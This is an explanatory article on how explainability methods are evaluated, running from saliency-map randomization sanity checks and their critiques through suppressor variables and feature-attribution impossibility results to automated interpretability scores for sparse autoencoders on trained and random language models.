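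Gradient maps tend to look speckled. One remedy is to multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value, which gives gradient times input:

$$E_{\text{grad} \odot \text{input}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the multiplication happens pixel by pixel.

Another problem is that the gradient can be zero for a pixel that matters. Suppose the score rises by 1 as a pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 1, and then stays level. If the pixel's brightness is 4, making it slightly brighter changes nothing, so its gradient is 0, but the score would be lower if the pixel were black. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over all the images between a baseline $b$, usually a black image, and the real one, as $t$ goes from 0 to 1:

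$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - b) \odot \int_0^1 E_{\text{grad}}\big(b + t\,(x - b)\big)\, dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the way from black to 4 and 0 after that, so it averages 1/4. Multiplying by 4 gives 1, which is what the pixel added to the score.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero on the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation also does this on the backward pass, keeping only the signals that raise the score. Its maps look like crisp drawings of the object.

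GradCAM traces the class score back to a late layer of the network rather than to the pixels. The activations in that layer form a stack of coarse grids, each showing roughly where in the image some pattern occurs. GradCAM weights each grid by how strongly that grid raises the class score on average, adds the grids together and drops the negative values. This produces a blurry patch over part of the image. Guided GradCAM multiplies the patch by the Guided Backpropagation map to add fine detail.

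### Two ways to destroy what a network learned

In their first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the image, and recomputed the map after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They also randomized one layer at a time while leaving the others intact, and repeated the tests on small networks that recognize handwritten digits or clothing.

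"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared the maps by eye and with several similarity scores. One was the rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by importance and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of them right. The shuffled labels had nothing to do with the images, so the network could only memorize them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the maps looked the same after training on those as after training on the real diagnoses, they could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

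Gradient maps and GradCAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. With random weights, their maps stayed almost the same on every network. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still highlighted most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them. Adebayo and colleagues also tried Guided Backpropagation on a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. The maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

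The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the comparison included the sign of each pixel's value, which is positive if the pixel raises the score and negative if it lowers it. After several steps of randomization, a bird was still visible in the maps, and the rank correlation between absolute values stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the first layers were randomized.

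### How a picture outlives its network

A model with only two inputs is enough to reproduce the split. Take $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and the input $x = (5, 0)$, and change the weights from $(2, 1)$ to $(-1, 3)$:

| | Weights (2, 1) | Weights (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 10 | −5 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Gradient times input | (10, 0) | (−5, 0) |
| Gradient times input, without signs and scaled to a maximum of 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

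The gradient is just the pair of weights, so it changes entirely. In gradient times input, the second number is zero whatever its weight is, because the input there is zero. All the importance goes to the first input both times, and only the minus sign reveals that this input now lowers the output. A map without signs marks the same input in the same way for two models that disagree. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same values as gradient times input here, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. (Adebayo and colleagues' own derivation halves them, apparently by a slip, but this doesn't affect the pattern.)

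*A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, points out that nearly 80% of a typical handwritten-digit image is black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives all of those pixels exactly zero for any network, so if signs are ignored, two maps will have a high rank correlation even if they agree on nothing else. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. Even that overstates the similarity, because two lists of random numbers multiplied by the same digit correlate at 0.42. With signs included, the correlation dropped to zero.

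Integrated gradients therefore depends on the network, at least on these images, but the usual display hides this. Sundararajan and Taly say they have not shown that such methods are trustworthy, and they agree that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers. Someone who sees only a map without signs still can't tell whether it came from a trained network or a random one.

Adebayo and colleagues compare Guided Backpropagation to an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. An edge detector uses no network or training data, but its output looks strikingly like Guided Backpropagation maps. The edge detector's output can even seem to explain a classification, since viewers expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline.

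Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, prove that a random network with one hidden layer and enough units will approximately reproduce its input under such methods:

$$R(x) \approx x$$

Each unit in the layer has a list of weights, which we can picture as an arrow, and in a random network the arrows point in all directions. A unit is active only if its arrow points to the same side as the image. Guided Backpropagation adds up the arrows of active units whose backward signal is positive. These all lean towards the image, and their sideways parts cancel out, so the sum points at the image. The plain gradient also includes arrows with negative signals, which it subtracts, so most of the image cancels out too.

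Other methods fail because their maps don't depend on the parameters of the later layers. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested eight methods that modify the backward calculation and found this problem in all of them except DeepLIFT. Several of these methods pass back only positive amounts of importance, called relevance. Suppose every layer has two units, and the first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, the split one layer down is 70/30, and if it all starts at the second, the split is 40/60. After three layers, the splits are 58/42 and 56/44, and after five they are both 57/43. By then it makes almost no difference where the relevance started, even though that is where the network chooses between classes. In one of Sixt and colleagues'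 examples, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical, much like the husky and flute maps that Rudin complained about.

### What a failure rules out

A randomized baseline is a control in which the same analysis is run on a model whose learned values have been replaced by random ones. Anything a completely random network's map shares with the original map must come from the image, the network's architecture or the explanation method, not from learning. Researchers have since applied the same reasoning to features inside language models and turned such comparisons into formal hypothesis tests.

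Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method that fails their tests is unsuitable for tasks that depend on the model or its training data. An engineer who wants to know why a classifier keeps making a mistake can't learn it from a map that would look the same if the classifier had never been trained. Such a map might still help someone study the architecture, which affects what even an untrained network computes.

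Passing is much weaker evidence. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh random noise every time would pass with an excellent score, because no two of its maps would be alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy and checklist from 2026, likewise calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for a practical task. The gradient's success does not show that people can do anything useful with gradient maps.

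The test has the great advantage that it can count against a method even when its saliency maps look good. Checking whether a map highlights the bird favours Guided Backpropagation, whose maps depict birds very well, whereas replacing the model's weights requires no participants and no opinion about what the map should highlight.

### Does the choice of images decide the result?

Even a failed test may be less conclusive than it looks. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) criticize the original tests for using images with a single object in the middle. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is all there is to highlight. A random network might highlight it because it stands out, and a trained one because it determines the answer. The two maps would then match even if the method were working perfectly.

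They conclude that the test should cover several tasks. If $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network, and $S(x; M)$ is now the map for image $x$ and network $M$, the effect of training on the map is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(t \mid x)$$

where $P(t \mid x)$ is the probability that an image like $x$ comes from task $t$. Adebayo and colleagues tested only natural tasks, such as naming the digit. Yona and Greenfeld added one in which the network had to say whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. For the same complete digit, Guided Backpropagation's map now differed clearly from the random network's.

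They also made pictures with two objects. In one experiment, each picture combined a photograph from a first group of five classes, such as an espresso, with one from a second group, such as a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. The researchers had designed the task, so they knew that the trained network's map was correct. The plain gradient did equally well, so they saw no reason to prefer Guided Backpropagation.

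This shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training. It is less clear that the method is safe to use, because the evidence is mostly example maps that Yona and Greenfeld compared by eye. Their tasks were also designed to make the early layers of a trained network differ from those of a random one, so the results are compatible with Sixt and colleagues' finding that the method ignores the later layers. On an ordinary photograph of one bird, a Guided Backpropagation map may be right, but it won't help anyone find out whether the network has learned anything about birds.

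Yona and Greenfeld don't dispute that an explanation should depend on the model. Their larger worry is that the test might be too easy to pass once researchers choose the tasks carefully. If so, it could not separate good methods from bad ones.

The results also depend on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, extended the tests to three programs that find objects in photographs. They used a checklist of visible features, such as whether the map looked like an edge drawing, to score how much the maps changed. Guided Backpropagation scored 7 with the detector EfficientDet-D0 but only 1 with Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 doesn't use the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to modify and becomes the plain gradient. The scores are based on 15 images and a good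 deal of judgement, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the Faster R-CNN maps pass.

### Noise scores best

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* with a contradiction between two tests. In the first, they randomized the network's weights, and Guided Backpropagation did poorly. In the second, they blurred the 30 regions that a map rated highest and recorded how far the network's prediction fell. A large fall suggests a faithful map, and on this test Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

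They give two explanations. The first is that noisy maps do well on similarity scores. They prove that a map whose pixels are unrelated scores close to the best possible on a common measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM). Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, so gradient maps may do well partly because they are noisy.

The other is that randomizing from the output downwards leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the whole network can't respond to it either, whatever the later weights are, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a random layer, and the activations in one are at least five times as large as those in the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if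 the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of matching it.

Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When the researchers randomized one late layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. The prediction had barely changed, so a good explanation should not have changed much either.

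These arguments apply best to partly randomized networks. They don't explain why a Guided Backpropagation map of an X-ray should look the same when every weight is random, although Zheng and colleagues' proof suggests why it might. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the blurring test also has a weakness, because it feeds the network pictures unlike those it trained on. They accept that changing the model should change its explanation, but they advise using the randomization test only to decide whether the map changes at all, and never to rank methods that pass.

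### Repaired tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test. Their first version, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps for 50 slightly altered copies of an image before comparing them, so that noise improves a method's score less. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps then looked much more alike before and after randomization, while Guided Backpropagation's result barely changed. On one network, the largest gap between methods shrank slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34.

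The second version, Efficient MPRT, drops the comparison between maps. It measures how disorderly a map is before and after the researchers randomize the entire network. They sort the pixels into bins by importance, and if $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$, the disorder (entropy) of a map $e$ and the resulting score are

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i \qquad\qquad \text{score} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

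where $\hat{e}$ is the map for the random network. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. The idea is that a random network is more uncertain about its answer, so an explanation of it should be more disorderly. Pure noise gains little here because it is equally disorderly both times.

The ranking of methods changed considerably. Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result. No method was best across all the networks and datasets, and a few sometimes ranked below random noise. Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the new versions scored higher than the original in all 16 comparisons, though once by only 0.001, and no test scored above 0.74.

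They report that every method they tried, including Guided Backpropagation, changed at least somewhat and so passes a yes-or-no test. Guided Backpropagation's well-known failure therefore depends partly on how much change a researcher requires. Adebayo and colleagues set no threshold, so two people could disagree about whether the same pair of maps shows that a method passed.

### The test in 2025 and 2026

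Developers still routinely run the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it to show that a new image classifier's built-in maps depend on its weights. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues' criticisms and keeps the test as a complementary check. *GeoXplain* (2026) applies it to maps that explain a weather forecasting model, and warns that passing doesn't establish that a map is scientifically valid.

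The choice of similarity score remains a problem. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a medical image classifier's built-in map after the model was randomized had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original map, where 1 means that the two have the same pattern. But the tenths of the image that each map ranked as most important overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. Smooth maps without negative values can have a high cosine similarity even when their highest values are in different places.

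*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease published in November, shows what the test can add to a more flattering result. SmoothGrad's most important pixel fell on the diseased part of a leaf more often than GradCAM's did. The researchers then randomized the network from the output downwards and measured how well each method's maps correlated with the originals, using 40 images of apple leaves:

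| Randomized so far | GradCAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifying layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Last feature layer as well | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Next group of layers as well | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because much of its map reflects low-level image structure rather than what the classifier learned, and advises readers to remember this when considering its success in finding disease. The caution is sensible, but the figures fit another explanation at least as well. SmoothGrad's correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.32 when the next group of layers was randomized, so the map did depend on something those layers had learned. They may have learned to detect diseased spots, and as Binder and colleagues argued, a faithful map could keep showing the spots until those layers were randomized.

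*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares both the maps and the backward calculations that produce them. It treats each calculation as a collection of routes from the output to the pixels, each with a probability, and measures how much the routes change when the weights do. For the two kinds of calculation it studied, the routes changed sharply as soon as the first layer was randomized, but the maps could still look alike. On one widely used image network, the maps from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation kept a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals after every layer was randomized, the highest of any method in the comparison. Much of the change in the routes disappeared when the method added them up to give each pixel a single number.

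## Linear weights and the demand for a formal definition

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers can show that a heat map doesn't depend on the network, but a map that passes this test may still be wrong. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026, first version 2024) that researchers can't settle whether an explanation is correct until they define correctness.

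Haufe and colleagues complain that developers usually write an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. One popular method, LIME, approximates a complicated model near a single input with a linear one, then reports the linear model's weights. Its developers never defined which features it should highlight, so nobody can say that it has highlighted the wrong ones. They suggested that a doctor who sees which symptoms led to a prediction of flu can decide whether to trust it. Haufe and colleagues think this advice could mislead the doctor, for a reason that arises even in a model with two weights.

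### A weight on pure noise

Suppose a sensor measures a quantity $z$ but also picks up interference $d$, which is independent of $z$. A second sensor picks up only the interference:

$$x_1 = z + d \qquad\qquad x_2 = d$$

The model $x_1 - x_2$ predicts $z$ perfectly. If $z = 1$ and $d = 3$, the inputs are $(4, 3)$ and the output is 1. The weights are 1 and −1, so the two inputs look equally important, but $x_2$ alone does not help predict $z$. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it only helps by removing noise from another variable.

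A scientist who wants to know what is related to $z$ would wrongly conclude from the −1 that $z$ tends to be low when $x_2$ is high. But the −1 is correct for an engineer who wants to know what the model uses. If the second sensor failed and read 0, the output would jump from 1 to 4.

A reader can't tell from the weights alone which of these questions they can be used to answer. Suppose another model has the same weights, but $x_1$ is the money paid into an account, $x_2$ is the money taken out, and the two vary independently. With 4 paid in and 3 taken out, the balance rises by 1. The arithmetic is identical, but now $x_2$ is related to the target, the quantity the model predicts. To tell the cases apart, a reader has to know how the inputs vary together in the data.

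Even "what the model uses" can be ambiguous. If the interference rises from 3 to 5, the inputs become $(6, 5)$ and the output is still 1. If only $x_2$ rises to 5, the output falls to −1. The formula depends on $x_2$, but the output doesn't change with the interference as long as both sensors work. Haufe and colleagues say such examples call into question the idea of a model "using a feature".

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example. A patient's blood glucose reading starts from a base of 85, plus some random noise. Each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast adds 0.4, and diabetes adds 40. Ignoring the noise, a reading of 125 could come from a diabetic patient who skipped breakfast or a healthy one who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate. For a given reading, then, a bigger breakfast means diabetes is less likely. Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a prediction among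 its features, therefore give high carbohydrate intake a negative score, as if a large breakfast protected people from diabetes. Martin and Haufe can reject that interpretation only because they know what causes what. They propose a version of the method that takes this causal knowledge as an input.

The same ambiguity affects audits. If a hiring model puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex, it may be using sex to predict job performance, or to correct some other measurement for an irrelevant difference between the sexes. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about watermarks. The horse classifier relied on a watermark that was correlated with horses in its data. A network could also give weight to a watermark unrelated to the class, just to subtract it from the pixels underneath, and a heat map might highlight both watermarks the same way.

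*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) treats the two questions as equally legitimate. Someone applying for a loan wants to know why the model made its prediction, while a biologist studying gene activity wants to know which genes matter in nature. This seems right, and it means neither reading of the −1 is correct in general.

### Testing attribution methods on suppressors

Haufe and colleagues do give one criterion, the statistical association property. If $e_j$ is the importance a method gives to feature $x_j$, and $y$ is the target, then

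$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \text{ and } y \text{ are statistically associated}$$

They regard this as necessary, though not sufficient, for checking models against expert knowledge, making scientific discoveries or choosing what to change in the real world. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), several of the same researchers derived formulas for what popular methods do with a two-feature problem like the one above. Most of the methods, including plain gradients, gave the suppressor non-zero importance.

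One exception, called Pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. In the sensor example the output is $z$, so

$$\text{Cov}(x_1, z) = \text{Var}(z) \qquad\qquad \text{Cov}(x_2, z) = 0$$

and the suppressor gets nothing.

Deletion tests of faithfulness don't detect the problem. Removing $x_2$ makes the predictions worse, so an explanation that assigns importance to $x_2$ scores well. Haufe and colleagues consider this a flaw in the tests. But if faithfulness means accuracy about what the model computes, the high score is the right answer to the engineer's question.

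*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that measured the problem. The experiment used 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths, and each dataset had 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class of an image affected two patches on the left side. A distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right, so a classifier could use the upper right to remove the distractor from the upper left. Nothing in the right half was associated with the class.

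With the strongest signal, the linear classifiers were almost always right. The researchers scored each method by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen class-related pixel above an unrelated one, where guessing gives 0.5. LIME levelled off at around 0.6, as did two methods that shuffle a feature's values and record how much worse the model does. SHAP, a widely used approximation of Shapley values, did moderately well, and Pattern came close to a perfect 1. Some methods gave much more importance to the upper right, which held only the distractor, than to the lower left, which held only the signal.

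Pattern's success is not very surprising, because the criterion is almost equivalent to covariance in linear data like these. The criterion also depends only on the data, so a program could score well by correlating each pixel with the correct labels, without using the classifier at all. Such a program would fail Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test.

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) moved on to problems that mostly require non-linear models. They tested sixteen methods on images of T-shaped and L-shaped blocks against noisy backgrounds, with 40,000 images per dataset. Smoothing the noise made neighbouring pixels resemble each other, which turned background pixels into suppressors, and most methods did worse. In two kinds of task with smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector beat nearly all of them. The blocks stood out unusually clearly in one of the two, which probably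 helped the edge detector.

A method designed to account for suppressors can still do badly. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended Pattern to non-linear models. They used the model's output instead of the true labels so that the result would explain the model and not just the task. Their method, PatternLocal, beat most others on the block images. But on brain scans with artificial lesions, 96.9% of the importance it assigned fell outside the lesions, compared with 89.4% for integrated gradients and 95.0% for an edge detector. They suspect that many small scores spread over the image inflated the error, and suggest that counting only the regions a method rates highest would be more realistic.

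### An impossibility result

In the sensor example, the weights describe the model accurately and are misleading only about the world. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular attribution methods can't be relied on even for questions about the model. Been Kim co-wrote both this paper and the 2017 one.

Their result covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over some baseline inputs $X$:

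$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

A feature attribution method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, the method gives each feature the same score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Suppose two models score loan applications using only income, on some scale. The applicant's income is 4 and the baseline is 0. Each model's output follows straight lines between the incomes shown, and the last line continues past 4:

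| | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Output at 4 | Score for income | Effect of earning slightly more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Model B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

With one feature, completeness forces the score to be $f(4) - f(0) = 1$ for both models. An applicant who takes a positive score to mean that a higher income would help is right about model A but wrong about model B.

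Any summary of a model will be the same for some pairs of different models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove something stronger, which is that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether the output rises or falls with income. Let $p_{\text{rise}}$ be their lowest chance of being right about any model whose output rises, and $p_{\text{fall}}$ their lowest chance for any model whose output falls. Then

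$$p_{\text{rise}} + p_{\text{fall}} \leq 1$$

A coin flip already achieves $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$.

The proof also assumes that the features vary continuously and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about. It further assumes that the user knows only that the model belongs to a class flexible enough to include bent lines like model B's, as reasonably large neural networks do. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee based on the scores alone, but because it concerns the worst case, it doesn't prove that the scores are useless for the networks people actually train.

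Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested whether attribution methods could be used to predict if raising a feature's value would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

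All the methods they tested still recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. A user can also skip attribution, change the inputs and watch the output. One worked case tests whether a 5% change in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs of the model are enough to identify over 90% of the sensitive models without any false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this wouldn't work for a whole photograph.

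*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different definition. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. The November 2026 version proves that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative when the function is smooth enough, and SHAP when the tree is shallow enough. These results fit with the gradient's success on tiny changes, because a function with no limit on how sharply it bends can take any value a short distance away. They also give some support to Rudin's preference for simple models, though suppressors can make even those misleading about the world.

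### Choosing the definition

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start from the question instead of the algorithm, and propose six steps:

1. Find out what the people involved need to know.
2. Turn each need into a precise problem with formal requirements.
3. Design a method that solves the problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on data with a known right answer.
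6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

They expect this to produce several definitions of a correct explanation. A regulator may ask whether sex unduly affects hiring decisions, a doctor whether a model relies on biologically irrelevant features, and a developer which inputs the model doesn't need. Stating a problem precisely can also reveal that solving it requires information nobody has. Researchers who formalized the search for the smallest real-world change that would reverse a decision found that a general solution requires complete knowledge of the causes involved, so they developed methods for cases with partial knowledge.

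A precise definition may still define the wrong thing. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally prove a formalization matches what people wanted, and they recommend interviews and agreement among people from different professions. So formalization still depends on informal judgement, although a written definition gives critics something specific to dispute.

Their own criterion shows how this can go wrong. A rejected loan applicant may need to know about a feature that changed the decision even if it has no association with repayment. The criterion can also fail scientists. Suppose two features are each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the target is their product. Together they determine the target, but neither alone helps predict it, so a method that satisfies the criterion must give both zero. Martin and Haufe use a similar example to argue that judging features one at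 a time is not enough, although their features take the values 0 and 1, so each carries some information. Haufe and colleagues note that other researchers want to use explanations for scientific discovery, and give the example of a disease related to a complex interaction between unknown genetic factors. Some of those factors might individually have no association with the disease.

Some tests can be run before there is a formal definition. The randomization test assumes only that an explanation should depend on the model, yet failing it is evidence against a method. The association property is also only a partial requirement, since a method that gave every feature zero would satisfy it.

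Application-grounded tests don't need a definition of a correct explanation, because they can count doctors' errors. Haufe and colleagues consider tests with people important but insufficient, because experts can reject a correct explanation or accept a wrong one. That is a good reason not to let users decide whether an explanation is correct, but researchers still need to test a formal definition with users, because an explanation can meet the definition and still leave a doctor no better at spotting the model's mistakes.

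## Sparse autoencoders: readable features from random parts

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define what makes an explanation correct before they build a method. Researchers who look for concepts inside language models have something close to a definition, but they have no list of a real model's concepts to check their results against. They rely on scores instead, and one popular score uses a language model in place of a human viewer. Two groups have found that such scores can stay high when much of the model, or part of the tool that explains it, is random.

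### Why neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. Researchers would like to say what each neuron (one position in the list) represents, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

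The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. Researchers call such a concept a feature, although the word also means one of a model's inputs. If $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly the feature is present, the activations for a token are

$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j$$

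and most of the $a_j$ are zero.

A layer with two neurons might store three features: French at $(1, 0)$, legal language at $(0, 1)$ and computer code at $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first neuron is active for both French and code, so neither name fits it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that tries to recover the features from the activations:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

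The encoder, on the left, calculates $z$, which has one number per feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder, on the right, rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features. Those directions are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training adjusts both parts to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

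The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild the activations from few active features.

Suppose the two neurons' activations are $(1.2, 1.6)$. These could represent code at a strength of 2, or French at 1.2 plus legal language at 1.6. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations exactly, but the penalty is $2\lambda$ for the first and $2.8\lambda$ for the second, so training favours code. It would do so even if the text were a French contract, because the loss does not depend on which features the network used.

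Newer designs control activity in other ways. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest numbers in $z$ for each token, and BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a whole batch of tokens. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. Matryoshka autoencoders are also trained to rebuild the activations using only the first part of their feature list, which encourages general concepts to appear there.

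### A language model in place of the viewer

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to inspect. Researchers therefore show a language model some passages on which a feature is strongly active and ask it for a short description. A language model then reads the description and predicts where the feature will be active in other text. This resembles forward simulation, with a language model as the participant. There are three common versions:

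- In simulation, the language model predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activity. This is expensive.
- In detection, it picks out the passages that contain an active token.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens are the active ones.

Suppose a feature is active on "judge" and "verdict", and its description is "legal terms". In a detection test with four passages, the language model correctly picks "The judge went home early" and "The verdict surprised everyone", and correctly rejects "It rained all night". But it also picks "She signed the lease", on which the feature is inactive, so its accuracy is $3/4 = 0.75$. A more precise description, such as "people and events in a courtroom", could raise this to 1 without any change to the feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without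 explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, objects that such scores mix up how interpretable the feature is with how well the language model described it. The paper therefore adapts the tests to work without a written description.

A feature that is active only on the word "span" has a different problem. The description "the word 'span'" makes its activity trivial to predict, so the score is close to perfect. But an autoencoder could find that feature in any network that treats "span" differently from other words, even if the network has learned nothing about language.

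### High scores for untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, adapted the randomization test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on heat maps. They worked with Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the ordinary models and on altered versions:

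- One version had random numbers for all its weights, with the same average and spread as the trained weights.
- Another was the same except that it kept the trained embeddings, which turn each token into its initial list of numbers.
- A third was the model as it had been before training started.
- As a noise control, they took the trained model and replaced every token's embedding with fresh random numbers each time the token occurred.

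They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write the descriptions and do the fuzzing test. The score was the probability that the model rated a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The random versions scored relatively low for the smallest models, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. Trained and random models were also generally closer to each other than to the noise control in how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations.

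The difference between the random models and the noise control suggests an explanation. A model with random weights still gives "span" the same initial numbers every time, so an autoencoder can learn to recognize it, but in the noise control there is nothing consistent to recognize. Heap and colleagues show that random layers needn't destroy this kind of structure. If the activations are a sparse sum of features, $x = Dz$, then multiplying them by a random matrix $W$ gives

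$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but the same features are active on the same tokens. In small experiments, random networks also seemed to make word vectors sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

They expected the features to differ even where the scores didn't, so they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. They did this by applying entropy, which Hedström and colleagues used to measure disorder in heat maps, to each token's share of the activity. With base-2 logarithms, a feature that is active only on "span" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of $\log_2 8 = 3$. In trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later layers hold more abstract concepts. In random models, it tended to be lower, and the features didn't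 become more complex in later layers. But the noise control had high entropy throughout, so a feature that responds to many tokens may just be incoherent, and entropy is informative only together with a score on which the noise control does badly.

When Adebayo and colleagues randomized an image classifier, the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed nearly the same. In the sparse autoencoder experiment, the features changed and only their average scores stayed similar. This experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the scores than against sparse autoencoders.

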